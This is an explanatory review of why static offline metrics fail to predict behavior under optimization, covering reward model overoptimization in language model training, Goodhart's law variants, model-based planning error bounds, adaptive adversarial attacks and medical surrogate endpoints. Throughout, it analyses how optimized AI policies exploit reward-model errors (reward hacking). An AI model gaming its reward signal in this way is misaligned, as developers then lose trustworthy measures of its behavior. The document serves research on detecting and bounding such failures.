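# Offline metrics that fail to predict behavior under closed-loop optimization

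## Static evaluation and closed-loop behavior: the basic ideas

An offline metric is a score for one part of a larger system, computed on data collected in advance. Engineers, drug regulators and security researchers rely on such scores because the outcome they care about is slow, expensive or dangerous to measure. But when another process adjusts its behavior to get good results from that part, a part with an excellent offline score can lead to bad outcomes, and two parts with the same score can lead to very different ones.

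The first example is a chatbot whose developers want it to give helpful answers. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, judging helpfulness or factual accuracy requires careful human checking. The developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use that model to score the many answers that nobody will read.

The *component* is the thing under evaluation, here the grading model. The *learner* is whatever optimizes against the component, here the chatbot in training. The *proxy score* is the number the component gives, which the learner can raise directly. The *true objective* is what the makers ultimately want, such as people's approval. *Static evaluation* means scoring the component on data fixed in advance, while no learner adapts to the component. *Closed-loop evaluation* means running the learner against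 the component and then measuring the true objective.

Closed-loop evaluation measures the behavior that matters, but each measurement requires a full optimization run. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) add in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that when the trained chatbot behaves badly, the result does not show whether the grading model or the training procedure was at fault. A static score that takes little compute is therefore appealing, provided it predicts the closed-loop result.

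### Four versions of the problem

| Component | Usual static metric | Learner | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: a model trained on people's comparisons to score an AI system's outputs | Pairwise accuracy: how often the preferred answer of a pair gets the higher score | The policy, meaning the model that produces the outputs | Human approval |
| Dynamics model: a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action | One-step likelihood: how much probability the model gave to the next states on record | A planner that searches for actions with good simulated results | Reward in the real environment |
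| Surrogate endpoint: a measurement, such as cholesterol, that stands in for the outcome patients care about | Correlation with that outcome | Drug developers and doctors who select treatments by the surrogate | Survival, or fewer heart attacks |
| Adversarial defense: a method for making a classifier withstand manipulated inputs | Accuracy under a fixed set of attacks | An attacker | Correct classification |

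*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes two optimizations with different goals. Training a dynamics model selects the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable, without using the reward. Control then selects the actions with the highest expected reward under that model. Lambert and colleagues took a model for balancing a pole on a cart and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The experiment shows that models with accurate predictions but poor control can exist close to good ones, but not how often ordinary training produces such models.

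Security researchers state the closed loop most explicitly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask every defense to come with a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A common capability limit says that the attacker may replace an input x by any x′ within a small distance ε of it. One standard measure of robustness is then

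E [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ],

where f is the classifier, y the correct label, D the distance and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets worse. The maximum inside the brackets is the learner. A static test replaces it with whatever altered inputs somebody happened to generate earlier. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs after studying the defense, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to be "of very limited utility".

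In the medical case, people do the optimizing rather than a gradient-following algorithm. Chemists keep the compounds that improve the surrogate, companies use it to choose doses, regulators may approve a drug based on it, and doctors adjust prescriptions until the laboratory value reaches a target. Selection of this kind is still optimization. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model selection pressure simply as a threshold, where only options whose metric reaches some value c are accepted. A treatment that reaches patients has usually passed several such thresholds. Treatments also act on the body by routes that bypass the surrogate, so a drug can improve a surrogate that correlates well with survival and still shorten lives (the "surrogate paradox").

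### One bad response in a thousand

A component can pass a static test and still fail under selection. Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary responses perfectly, but one in every 1,000 responses from the policy is worthless and contains a trick of wording that earns it a very high proxy score.

The static test uses pairs of randomly drawn responses. A pair contains a flawed response with probability 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%. The reward model gets those pairs wrong and all others right, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A more realistic reward model that gets 80% of ordinary pairs right would drop to about 79.8%. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so this drop would be too small to detect.

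Now suppose a learner chooses responses by *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At least one candidate is flawed with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and in that case a flawed response is always selected. For n = 1,000, the probability is 63%. If the true quality of ordinary responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and flawed responses count as 0, the average quality of the selected response is 0.999ⁿ × n/(n+1).

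| Candidates (n) | Chance that a flawed response wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks near n = 31. By n = 1,000, the winner is on average worse than a response picked at random, though the reward model's accuracy is 99.8% throughout. This is *overoptimization*, where the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls.

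A larger test set would not help much. A million pairs would contain about 2,000 affected ones, and accuracy would still be 99.8%, because accuracy weights each error by how often it occurs. The sample may contain no examples of rarer flaws. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so they recommend searching for it instead.

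The position of errors in the proxy ranking matters far more than their number. The example places the flawed responses at the very top by design. If they had middling scores, accuracy would drop by about 0.1 points instead of 0.2, and best-of-1,000 would almost never pick one.

### Feedback and optimization pressure

People use "closed loop" for two different effects, which often occur together.

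*Feedback* means that a component's outputs, or the actions people and machines take on them, change its later inputs. In a static test, a dynamics model predicts one step ahead from a recorded state. A planner that looks fifty steps ahead feeds each prediction back in as the next starting point, so a small error at step one shifts every later prediction. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists this compounding error as one of the main forms of mismatch between accuracy and reward. The forecast drifts even when nothing is being optimized, such as when the actions come from a fixed random list.

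*Optimization pressure* means that the learner moves toward inputs on which the component errs in the learner's favor. Best-of-n sampling has this effect without feedback, since no candidate influences a later one. Standard training against a reward model has almost no feedback either. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that the prompts come from a fixed dataset and that a completion does not determine the next prompt, whereas a thermostat's action changes the temperature it reads next. Conversations with several turns reintroduce feedback. Planning in a learned simulator involves both optimization pressure and feedback, and so does medical practice, where a doctor reads a laboratory value, changes the dose and reads the value again. Training a simulator on longer forecasts may reduce compounding error, but it does not by itself stop a planner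 from finding inputs for which the simulator's predictions are too favorable.

Optimization pressure differs from ordinary distribution shift, in which a system meets inputs unlike those in its test set because the world has changed. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a chatbot gains users in another country. Such inputs have no particular relation to the component's errors, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. A learner optimizing against the component moves toward inputs the component overestimates and away from those it underestimates, so the errors no longer cancel. If developers repair one flaw, the learner drifts toward the next. Because the inputs that matter depend on both the component and the learner, it is hard to collect the right test set beforehand. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers tuned the existing attacks against existing defenses. Those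 attacks may therefore fail against a new defense that is no stronger than the old ones.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, but may also act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. A static score can therefore overstate or understate how well a model will work in closed-loop use.

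Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, as Lambert defines the terms. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns high proxy scores even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treat overfitting as a special case, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. Testing on new prompts exposes overfitting, but it doesn't reveal overoptimization if the same reward model scores the outputs.

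### Measuring how hard the learner pushes

*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy itself, whereas best-of-n only filters the policy's outputs. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Much of the research on reward models uses the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). Each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so the changes accumulate.

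The usual gauge of distance traveled is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E [ log π(y) − log π₀(y) ], with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π favors outputs that π₀ rarely produces. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. OpenAI describes a special case in which the new policy draws from the old one until an output falls in a chosen subset. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of the subset's probability under the old policy. For example, keeping only the best 1% of outputs gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

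Best-of-n does something close to keeping the top 1/n of outputs, which would cost log n. The standard formula is slightly lower:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

This gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000. In the invented example, quality peaked at roughly 2.5 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a policy with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact for long free-text answers, which hardly ever repeat, but can be far too high for yes-or-no questions.

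Best-of-n suits light optimization because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning moves the policy further. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps without a penalty on that divergence. Trainers commonly limit this growth by maximizing the proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Lambert reports that most implementations in 2026 include such a penalty.

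KL divergence is a useful gauge within one method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar gain. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect any score, and a small, targeted change can transform behavior while increasing KL divergence only slightly. To track the true objective during optimization, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth.

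Other fields measure pressure in their own units. For attacks on a classifier, the unit is the permitted distance ε or the number of queries. For a planner, it is the number of action sequences the planner tries. Medicine has no agreed unit, but the closest is perhaps the number of compounds and doses a company screened before the trial.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general name for these failures comes from monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later; Gao and colleagues trace it to a 1996 paper by Keith Hoskin. Both wordings leave open how the collapse happens, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms:

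- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the gap between proxy and goal, so the winner tends to disappoint, like the basketball players whom a team drafts for height alone in the example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- **Extremal:** selection pushes into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** an intervention breaks the link that made the proxy informative, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
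- **Adversarial:** other agents with goals of their own exploit the measure, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The flawed responses in the invented example show extremal failure. Attacks on classifiers are adversarial failures almost by definition, and drugs that change a surrogate without affecting the disease are examples of causal failure. These labels overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the mechanisms often act together. No choice of proxy avoids regressional failure, since any inexact measure has some error to select on. In the simplest mathematical model of regressional failure, where quality and error are normally distributed, quality falls short of the measured score but never declines as selection gets stronger.

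## Theory: selecting on an imperfect score

### True value plus independent noise

The simplest model of a proxy score adds random noise to the true value:

s = v + z.

Here v is a candidate's true value, z the error and s the proxy score. Both v and z follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean zero. Their variances are σ² for the true value and τ² for the error, and the two are independent. The best prediction of v from s multiplies s by the regression slope, Cov(v, s)/Var(s). Because the error is independent of the true value, the covariance is just σ², so

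E[v | s] = s × σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The fraction is the share of a proxy gain that is real. It does not depend on s, so it is the same under light and heavy selection. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds for non-normal noise that stays within narrow bounds.

When the true value and the noise have equal variance, on average half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true value. Suppose both variances are 1 and a learner picks the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 100. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. Proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's proxy score averages 3.55 and its true value averages 1.77. Selecting on true value would give an average of 2.51, so the noise removes about 29% of the achievable gain.

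The model also fixes pairwise accuracy. Wen and colleagues wrote it as an integral and solved it numerically, but it has a closed form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(σ/τ)/π.

Equal variances give 75%. Combining the two formulas shows that the real share of the gain is cos²(π × accuracy).

| Pairwise accuracy | Real share of the proxy gain | True gain from best-of-100, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.77 |
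| 70% | 35% | 1.47 |
| 75% | 50% | 1.77 |
| 80% | 65% | 2.03 |
| 90% | 90% | 2.38 |
| 100% | 100% | 2.51 |

This model does not fit every real reward model, since Wen and colleagues found outliers from its predicted curve. If it did, accuracy on a fixed test would determine the result of best-of-n for every n, the more accurate of two reward models would always be the better one to optimize, and nobody would need closed-loop evaluation.

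Overoptimization also cannot occur in this model, because expected true value rises in proportion to the proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores rose and then fell, and concluded that either the noise in their reward models violated the theory's assumptions or some other mechanism was at work.

Even in this harmless case, the correlation between score and true value weakens among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this correlation falls slowly towards zero as selection tightens. With equal variances, it is 0.71 among all candidates and about 0.30 among the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form because the true value keeps growing. A weak correlation among the top scorers is therefore poor evidence of harm.

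Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption of independence while keeping the distributions normal. If the true value and the error have covariance c, the slope becomes

(σ² + c)/(σ² + τ² + 2c).

It turns negative only if c is below −σ². In that case, higher scores go with lower true values across the whole population, and pairwise accuracy is below 50%. So as long as true value and error are jointly normal, an ordinary static test detects any proxy that would do harm under selection.

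### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose a candidate's proxy score of 10 is the sum of its true value, which comes from a standard normal distribution, and an error. The true value and the error may each be 5, or the true value may be 0 and the error 10. If the error is also standard normal, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because two moderately rare events are far more probable together than one extremely rare one. If the density of the error instead falls with the cube of its size, the all-error explanation is about 34,000 times as likely as the even split. The highest scores then carry almost no information about true value.

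Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this intuition into a theorem about accepting only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. It has four conditions:

- The error and the true value are independent.
- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed: the sum of two draws is very large about twice as often as a single draw is.
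- The tail of the true value is lighter than that of the error by more than a factor of t, where t is the threshold.

As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted candidates then returns to the population average, even if selection raised it at lower thresholds. Kwa and colleagues also proved a converse result. The expected true value grows without limit if the error is independent of the true value and has a tail that falls faster than any exponential, and the true value has a finite mean but no upper bound.

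The exponential distribution lies between these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang modeled the error as exponential and the true value as uniform between 0 and 1, and found that past a certain threshold, further selection has no effect on the true value. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, they found that the correlation among top scorers can become negative, so that further selection lowers the true value. Their rough rule for such errors is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. A correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping only the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few proxies in any field come close to.

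Limiting KL divergence does not rule out this failure. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. That policy adds a little probability to outputs with enormous scores. For instance, suppose scores above t have probability 1/t³ under the starting policy, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t. The average score rises by roughly 10 or more, while the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one cannot have a much higher average true value.

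The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and divergence, which could let the true value grow too. They also show that relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, the true value is unbounded, and the proxy scores vary continuously.

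Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal. So did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot, though its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings with high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. This is decent evidence that both models' scores have light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove light-tailed errors.

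### Errors that depend on the true value

If a score's error were light-tailed and independent of true quality, selecting harder on the score would be guaranteed to keep improving quality, yet Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and quality are dependent. Whatever earns an output an undeservedly high score may also make the output worse. They also leave open that better searches would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

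In their example of dependence, the true value is standard normal. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2, and all others get no error. The error averages zero at every true value, and there are no heavy tails. But a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large positive error, so the winner's expected true value stays bounded however hard one selects. If every candidate instead got a normal error with standard deviation 2, independent of true value, the winner's expected true value would grow without limit.

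In a model by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the average true value of accepted candidates approaches zero, the lowest value possible, as the score threshold m rises. True value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and worse candidates tend to have larger errors. Across all candidates, the error follows a power law with smallest value η and a density proportional to the error's size raised to the power −b. For high m, the average true value of accepted candidates is about (η/m)^(b−1).

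With b = 3 and η = 0.1, the proxy still ranks most ordinary pairs correctly. Candidates scoring above 7, about one in 800, have an average true value near 6.5. Among those scoring above 15, about one in 22,000, the average is roughly 0.1, far worse than a random pick. Larger values of b mean lighter tails but a steeper fall in true value in this model. The rule that heavier tails are worse therefore holds for independent errors but not in general.

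El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a more extreme case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst candidates. Strong enough selection then drives the expected true value towards minus infinity. A developer who checked the average error and its spread separately for good, middling and bad outputs would find nothing wrong.

### How much gain the preference data can support

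These results take the proxy's errors as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true gain a given amount of preference data can support, whatever method turns the data into a proxy. In their model:

- Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ.
- Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p, the *overlap*, which stands for how well data from one prompt carry over to another.
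- The dataset holds M pairwise comparisons, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt to come.
- The starting policy ignores reward, and the optimized policy may move at most K nats of KL divergence away from it.

The true gain then has two upper limits, one from K and one from M.

For the limit from K, Aouad and colleagues start from a general inequality. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q,

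E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[e^f].

Let Q be the result of the starting policy and P that of the optimized one, and let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the average, for some positive t. Because the starting policy ignores reward, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). As a check, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of about 3.62 nats, so the limit is 2.69σ, and perfect selection among 100 candidates falls below that, at 2.51σ.

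The limit from M rests on counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are possible answers to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields an expected gain of zero. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the best above-average reward among the compared responses (or zero if there is none). The quantity e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the same exponential over all those responses, so

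E[e^(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2).

Jensen's inequality gives t E[Z] ≤ log E[e^(tZ)]. Choosing the best t as before yields E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Since both limits apply,

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Because of the logarithm under the square root, the data ceiling rises very slowly as data is added. At p = 1, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from about 4.45σ to 5.39σ, or 21% more for a hundred times the data. Doubling the ceiling of 4.45σ would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. Lower overlap also reduces the ceiling considerably. At p = 0.001, the ceilings for the same two datasets are 2.47σ and 3.90σ.

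Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable dataset and proxy can reach the same order of gain. Their construction uses about √(2M) responses and compares every pair. For large budgets, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. With noisy labels, the upper bound is unchanged and the lower bound has the same form with a smaller constant.

They advise increasing K like log(pM). If K grows more slowly, the developer forgoes gains that the data would support, and if it grows faster, the learner risks overoptimizing. In best-of-n terms, the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to pM. This rate does not give a stopping point for a particular reward model, and p has no standard measurement.

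To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached at any n. They also tried *exponential tilting*, which reweights the starting policy's responses to favor high proxy scores. The peak gain was nearly linear in √(log M), with an R² of 97% to 99% for noise-free labels and 95% to 96% for noisy ones.

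The experiment firmly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, whose fits for the smallest proxy had R² values of 57% and 80%. It gives weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. Over this range √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and for the smallest proxy a line in log M fits almost as well (R² of 99.0% against 99.2%). For the two larger proxies, statistical tests on noise-free labels did favor √(log M). The researchers located each peak using the gold scores, which a developer would not have, and they did not train any policy by reinforcement learning.

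The theory also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing some responses gives no information about the others. Real reward models are useful because they generalize to new responses, and only p can represent that generalization in the formula.

The bound's main limitation for choosing between reward models is that it depends only on σ, K, p and M. Two reward models trained on equally large datasets have the same bound, even if one is far easier for a learner to exploit. The bound also limits only how much true reward can rise, not how much it can fall. In the construction that comes close to the bound, each response's proxy score is its expected true reward given the data. The expected true gain then equals the expected proxy gain, so extra optimization pressure never lowers expected true reward. Overoptimization arises because trained reward models differ from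 this ideal proxy, and neither M nor K measures how much they differ.

### Running into a boundary

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall of the true objective without relying on random errors. They use a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions, with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. In these coordinates, the possible policies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, and expected reward is a linear function of position. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

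In an invented example, a policy has two adjustable frequencies, x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 2. The proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y. The learner starts with both frequencies near zero and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so it adds two units of x for every unit of y. When x reaches its limit of 1, y is 0.5, the proxy reward is 2.5 and the true reward is 1.5. After that, the learner can raise the proxy only by raising y. As y increases to 2, the proxy reward rises to 4 and the true reward falls to 0.

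The angle between the two rewards is 53 degrees. Suppose the true reward is instead 0.4x + 2.2y, which lies at the same angle on the other side of the proxy. This reward keeps rising throughout optimization of the proxy. The angle is a sensible static measure of error, but optimizing the proxy can have opposite effects on two true rewards at the same angle from it, depending on where the boundaries lie.

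Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small artificial environments, reward pairs and settings, and found that true reward dropped in 19.3% of them. They also derived a rule that stops the learner once the proxy gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector, where θ is an upper bound on the angle. In the example, the threshold is 1.79 and the gain per unit falls from 2.24 to 1 at the boundary, so the learner stops there.

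The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a drop for every possible true reward within the angle θ. The guarantee no longer holds if θ is set too low. The explanation depends on the assumption that training roughly follows the steepest path. Computing that path exactly is infeasible even in moderately large environments, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

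### Proxies that are safe at any pressure

A developer might hope for a proxy that is imperfect but safe to maximize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two reward functions *unhackable* if no policy scores higher than another under one reward but lower under the other. Ties are allowed, so the proxy may score two policies equally even when their true rewards differ.

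They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because it then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the good proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues proved that in any finite Markov decision process, if the policies include all stochastic ones, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically unless one of them is constant. This again follows from linearity,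 because two linear functions with different directions put some pair of points in opposite orders in any region that has volume. The result still holds if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, since those sets also have volume. But for a finite set of policies with at least two distinct behaviors, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

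Under this strict definition, one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is trivial or no learner would ever reach them. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out guaranteeing that a proxy is safe however hard it is optimized, but it gives no way to rank the imperfect proxies that developers have.

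In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. They start from a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward, and define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leads to lower true reward than the base policy. The proxy correlates with the true value before selection in both the Gaussian model with independent noise and Majka and El-Mhamdi's collapsing example, but only the collapsing example produces reward hacking under this definition.

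## Theory: what a held-out score leaves out

A held-out score is computed on data that was not used to train the component. It measures the kind of correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition starts from, but it leaves out which situations the learner will cause, why the proxy and the goal agree, and how fast a particular learner can improve by following the proxy.

### Coverage: errors in states the test data rarely contain

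The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, links a dynamics model's one-step errors to its error over a whole run. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, so a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. A policy's value is its expected discounted sum of rewards, which is at most 1/(1−γ).

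Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces when it predicts the next state from any state and action. If the model has the rewards right, then for every policy π

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²,

where V is the value in the real environment and V̂ the value in the model.

The proof compares the two values one step at a time. In a single step the model misplaces at most δ of the probability, and that can change the later value by at most δ/(1−γ). From the next step on, the same comparison starts again. The largest possible gap G therefore satisfies

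G ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γG,

and solving for G gives the lemma. One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects the number of steps at which the model can err, and the other the reward that one error can cost. An error of ε in the predicted reward adds only ε/(1−γ), because it does not send the simulation to a wrong state.

With γ = 0.99, 1/(1−γ) is 100 and its square is 10,000. A model that misplaces 1% of the probability may then misestimate a policy's value by 99, although no policy can be worth more than 100.

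Lobel and Parr found that the classic proof overcounts, since it lets the model misplace probability that it has already misplaced. After t steps, the real and the simulated state distributions still overlap by at least (1−δ)ᵗ. Adding up the overlap instead gives

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

| Misplaced probability δ | Classic bound (γ = 0.99) | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
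| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

No tighter bound can follow from δ alone, because a two-state example attains this one. In the real environment, the first state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but in the model it moves with probability δ at each step to a second state, where the reward is 0 forever.

The policy a learner picks because it looks best in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, since the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one, each by as much as the bound.

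All this assumes a limit on the error in every state, whereas a held-out score is an average over recorded states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. The same argument works with visits in the real environment:

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × E[δ(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from d_π.

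Here δ(s, a) is the misplaced probability in state s after action a, and d_π is the distribution of the policy's visits, with later visits discounted. The test set has its own distribution, d_test. Let κ be the largest value of d_π/d_test over all states and actions. Then

E_π[δ] = E_test[δ × d_π/d_test] ≤ κ × E_test[δ].

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) prove a general form of this step for sets of policies. The error under the learner is at most κ times the error on the test set.

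Suppose a model is completely wrong in one state, which makes up one in a million test transitions, and right everywhere else. Its average test error is 0.0001%. For a learner that spends half its time in that state, κ = 500,000 and the model's average error is 50%. If the test data do not contain the state, the measured error is zero. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) defines the ratio as infinite in such cases, and Dann and colleagues write that "the guarantee is void".

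The ratio can become very large even when the data cover every state. Suppose each recorded action was chosen from two options by a fair coin flip, and each sequence of actions leads to a different state. A policy that always follows one 50-step sequence reaches its final state about 10¹⁵ times as often as the recorded behavior did.

The argument also applies to reward models, without the horizon factor. Under best-of-n sampling, the ratio is at most n, because a response cannot be selected more often than it appears among the n candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, even when the KL divergence is small. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy only 0.15 nats from its starting point made the highest-scoring outputs ten million times as likely.

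### Why the bound is often loose

The lemma covers the worst case, in which the largest error occurs where it does the most harm, but many errors do no harm. Dann and colleagues imagine an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the next image badly but still gives the correct value for every policy.

The horizon factor also assumes that one wrong step can cost all later reward. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) replaces this assumption with smoothness, for systems without randomness in which similar states and actions lead to similar next states. Let g be the most by which a gap between two states can grow in one step, including the policy's reaction to it. The error in predicted position then enters with a factor proportional to

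1/((1−γ)(1−γg)).

For γ = 0.99, this is about 198 if gaps halve at each step (g = 0.5) and 10,000 if they persist (g = 1). The bound no longer exists once γg reaches 1. A mediocre simulator may therefore work far better for a damped mechanical system than the classic lemma suggests, though this may not hold for a chaotic system.

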